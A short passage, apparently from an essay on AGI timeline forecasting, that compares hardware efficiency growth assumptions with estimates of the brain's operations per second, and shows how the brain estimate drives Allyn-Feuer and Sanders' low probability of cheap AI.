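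Other parts of a forecast are sometimes more uncertain than the hardware. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that modest changes in estimates of the brain's efficiency can move some timelines by decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to become at most about 100 times as efficient within 15 years. That is growth of up to 36 percent a year, well above the 22 percent used here, so pessimism about chips contributes little to their low probability of cheap AI. Their estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Mead's count, contributes more. They allowed for an error of that size in either direction, but someone starting from Mead's count would get a much higher probability from the same hardware forecast.
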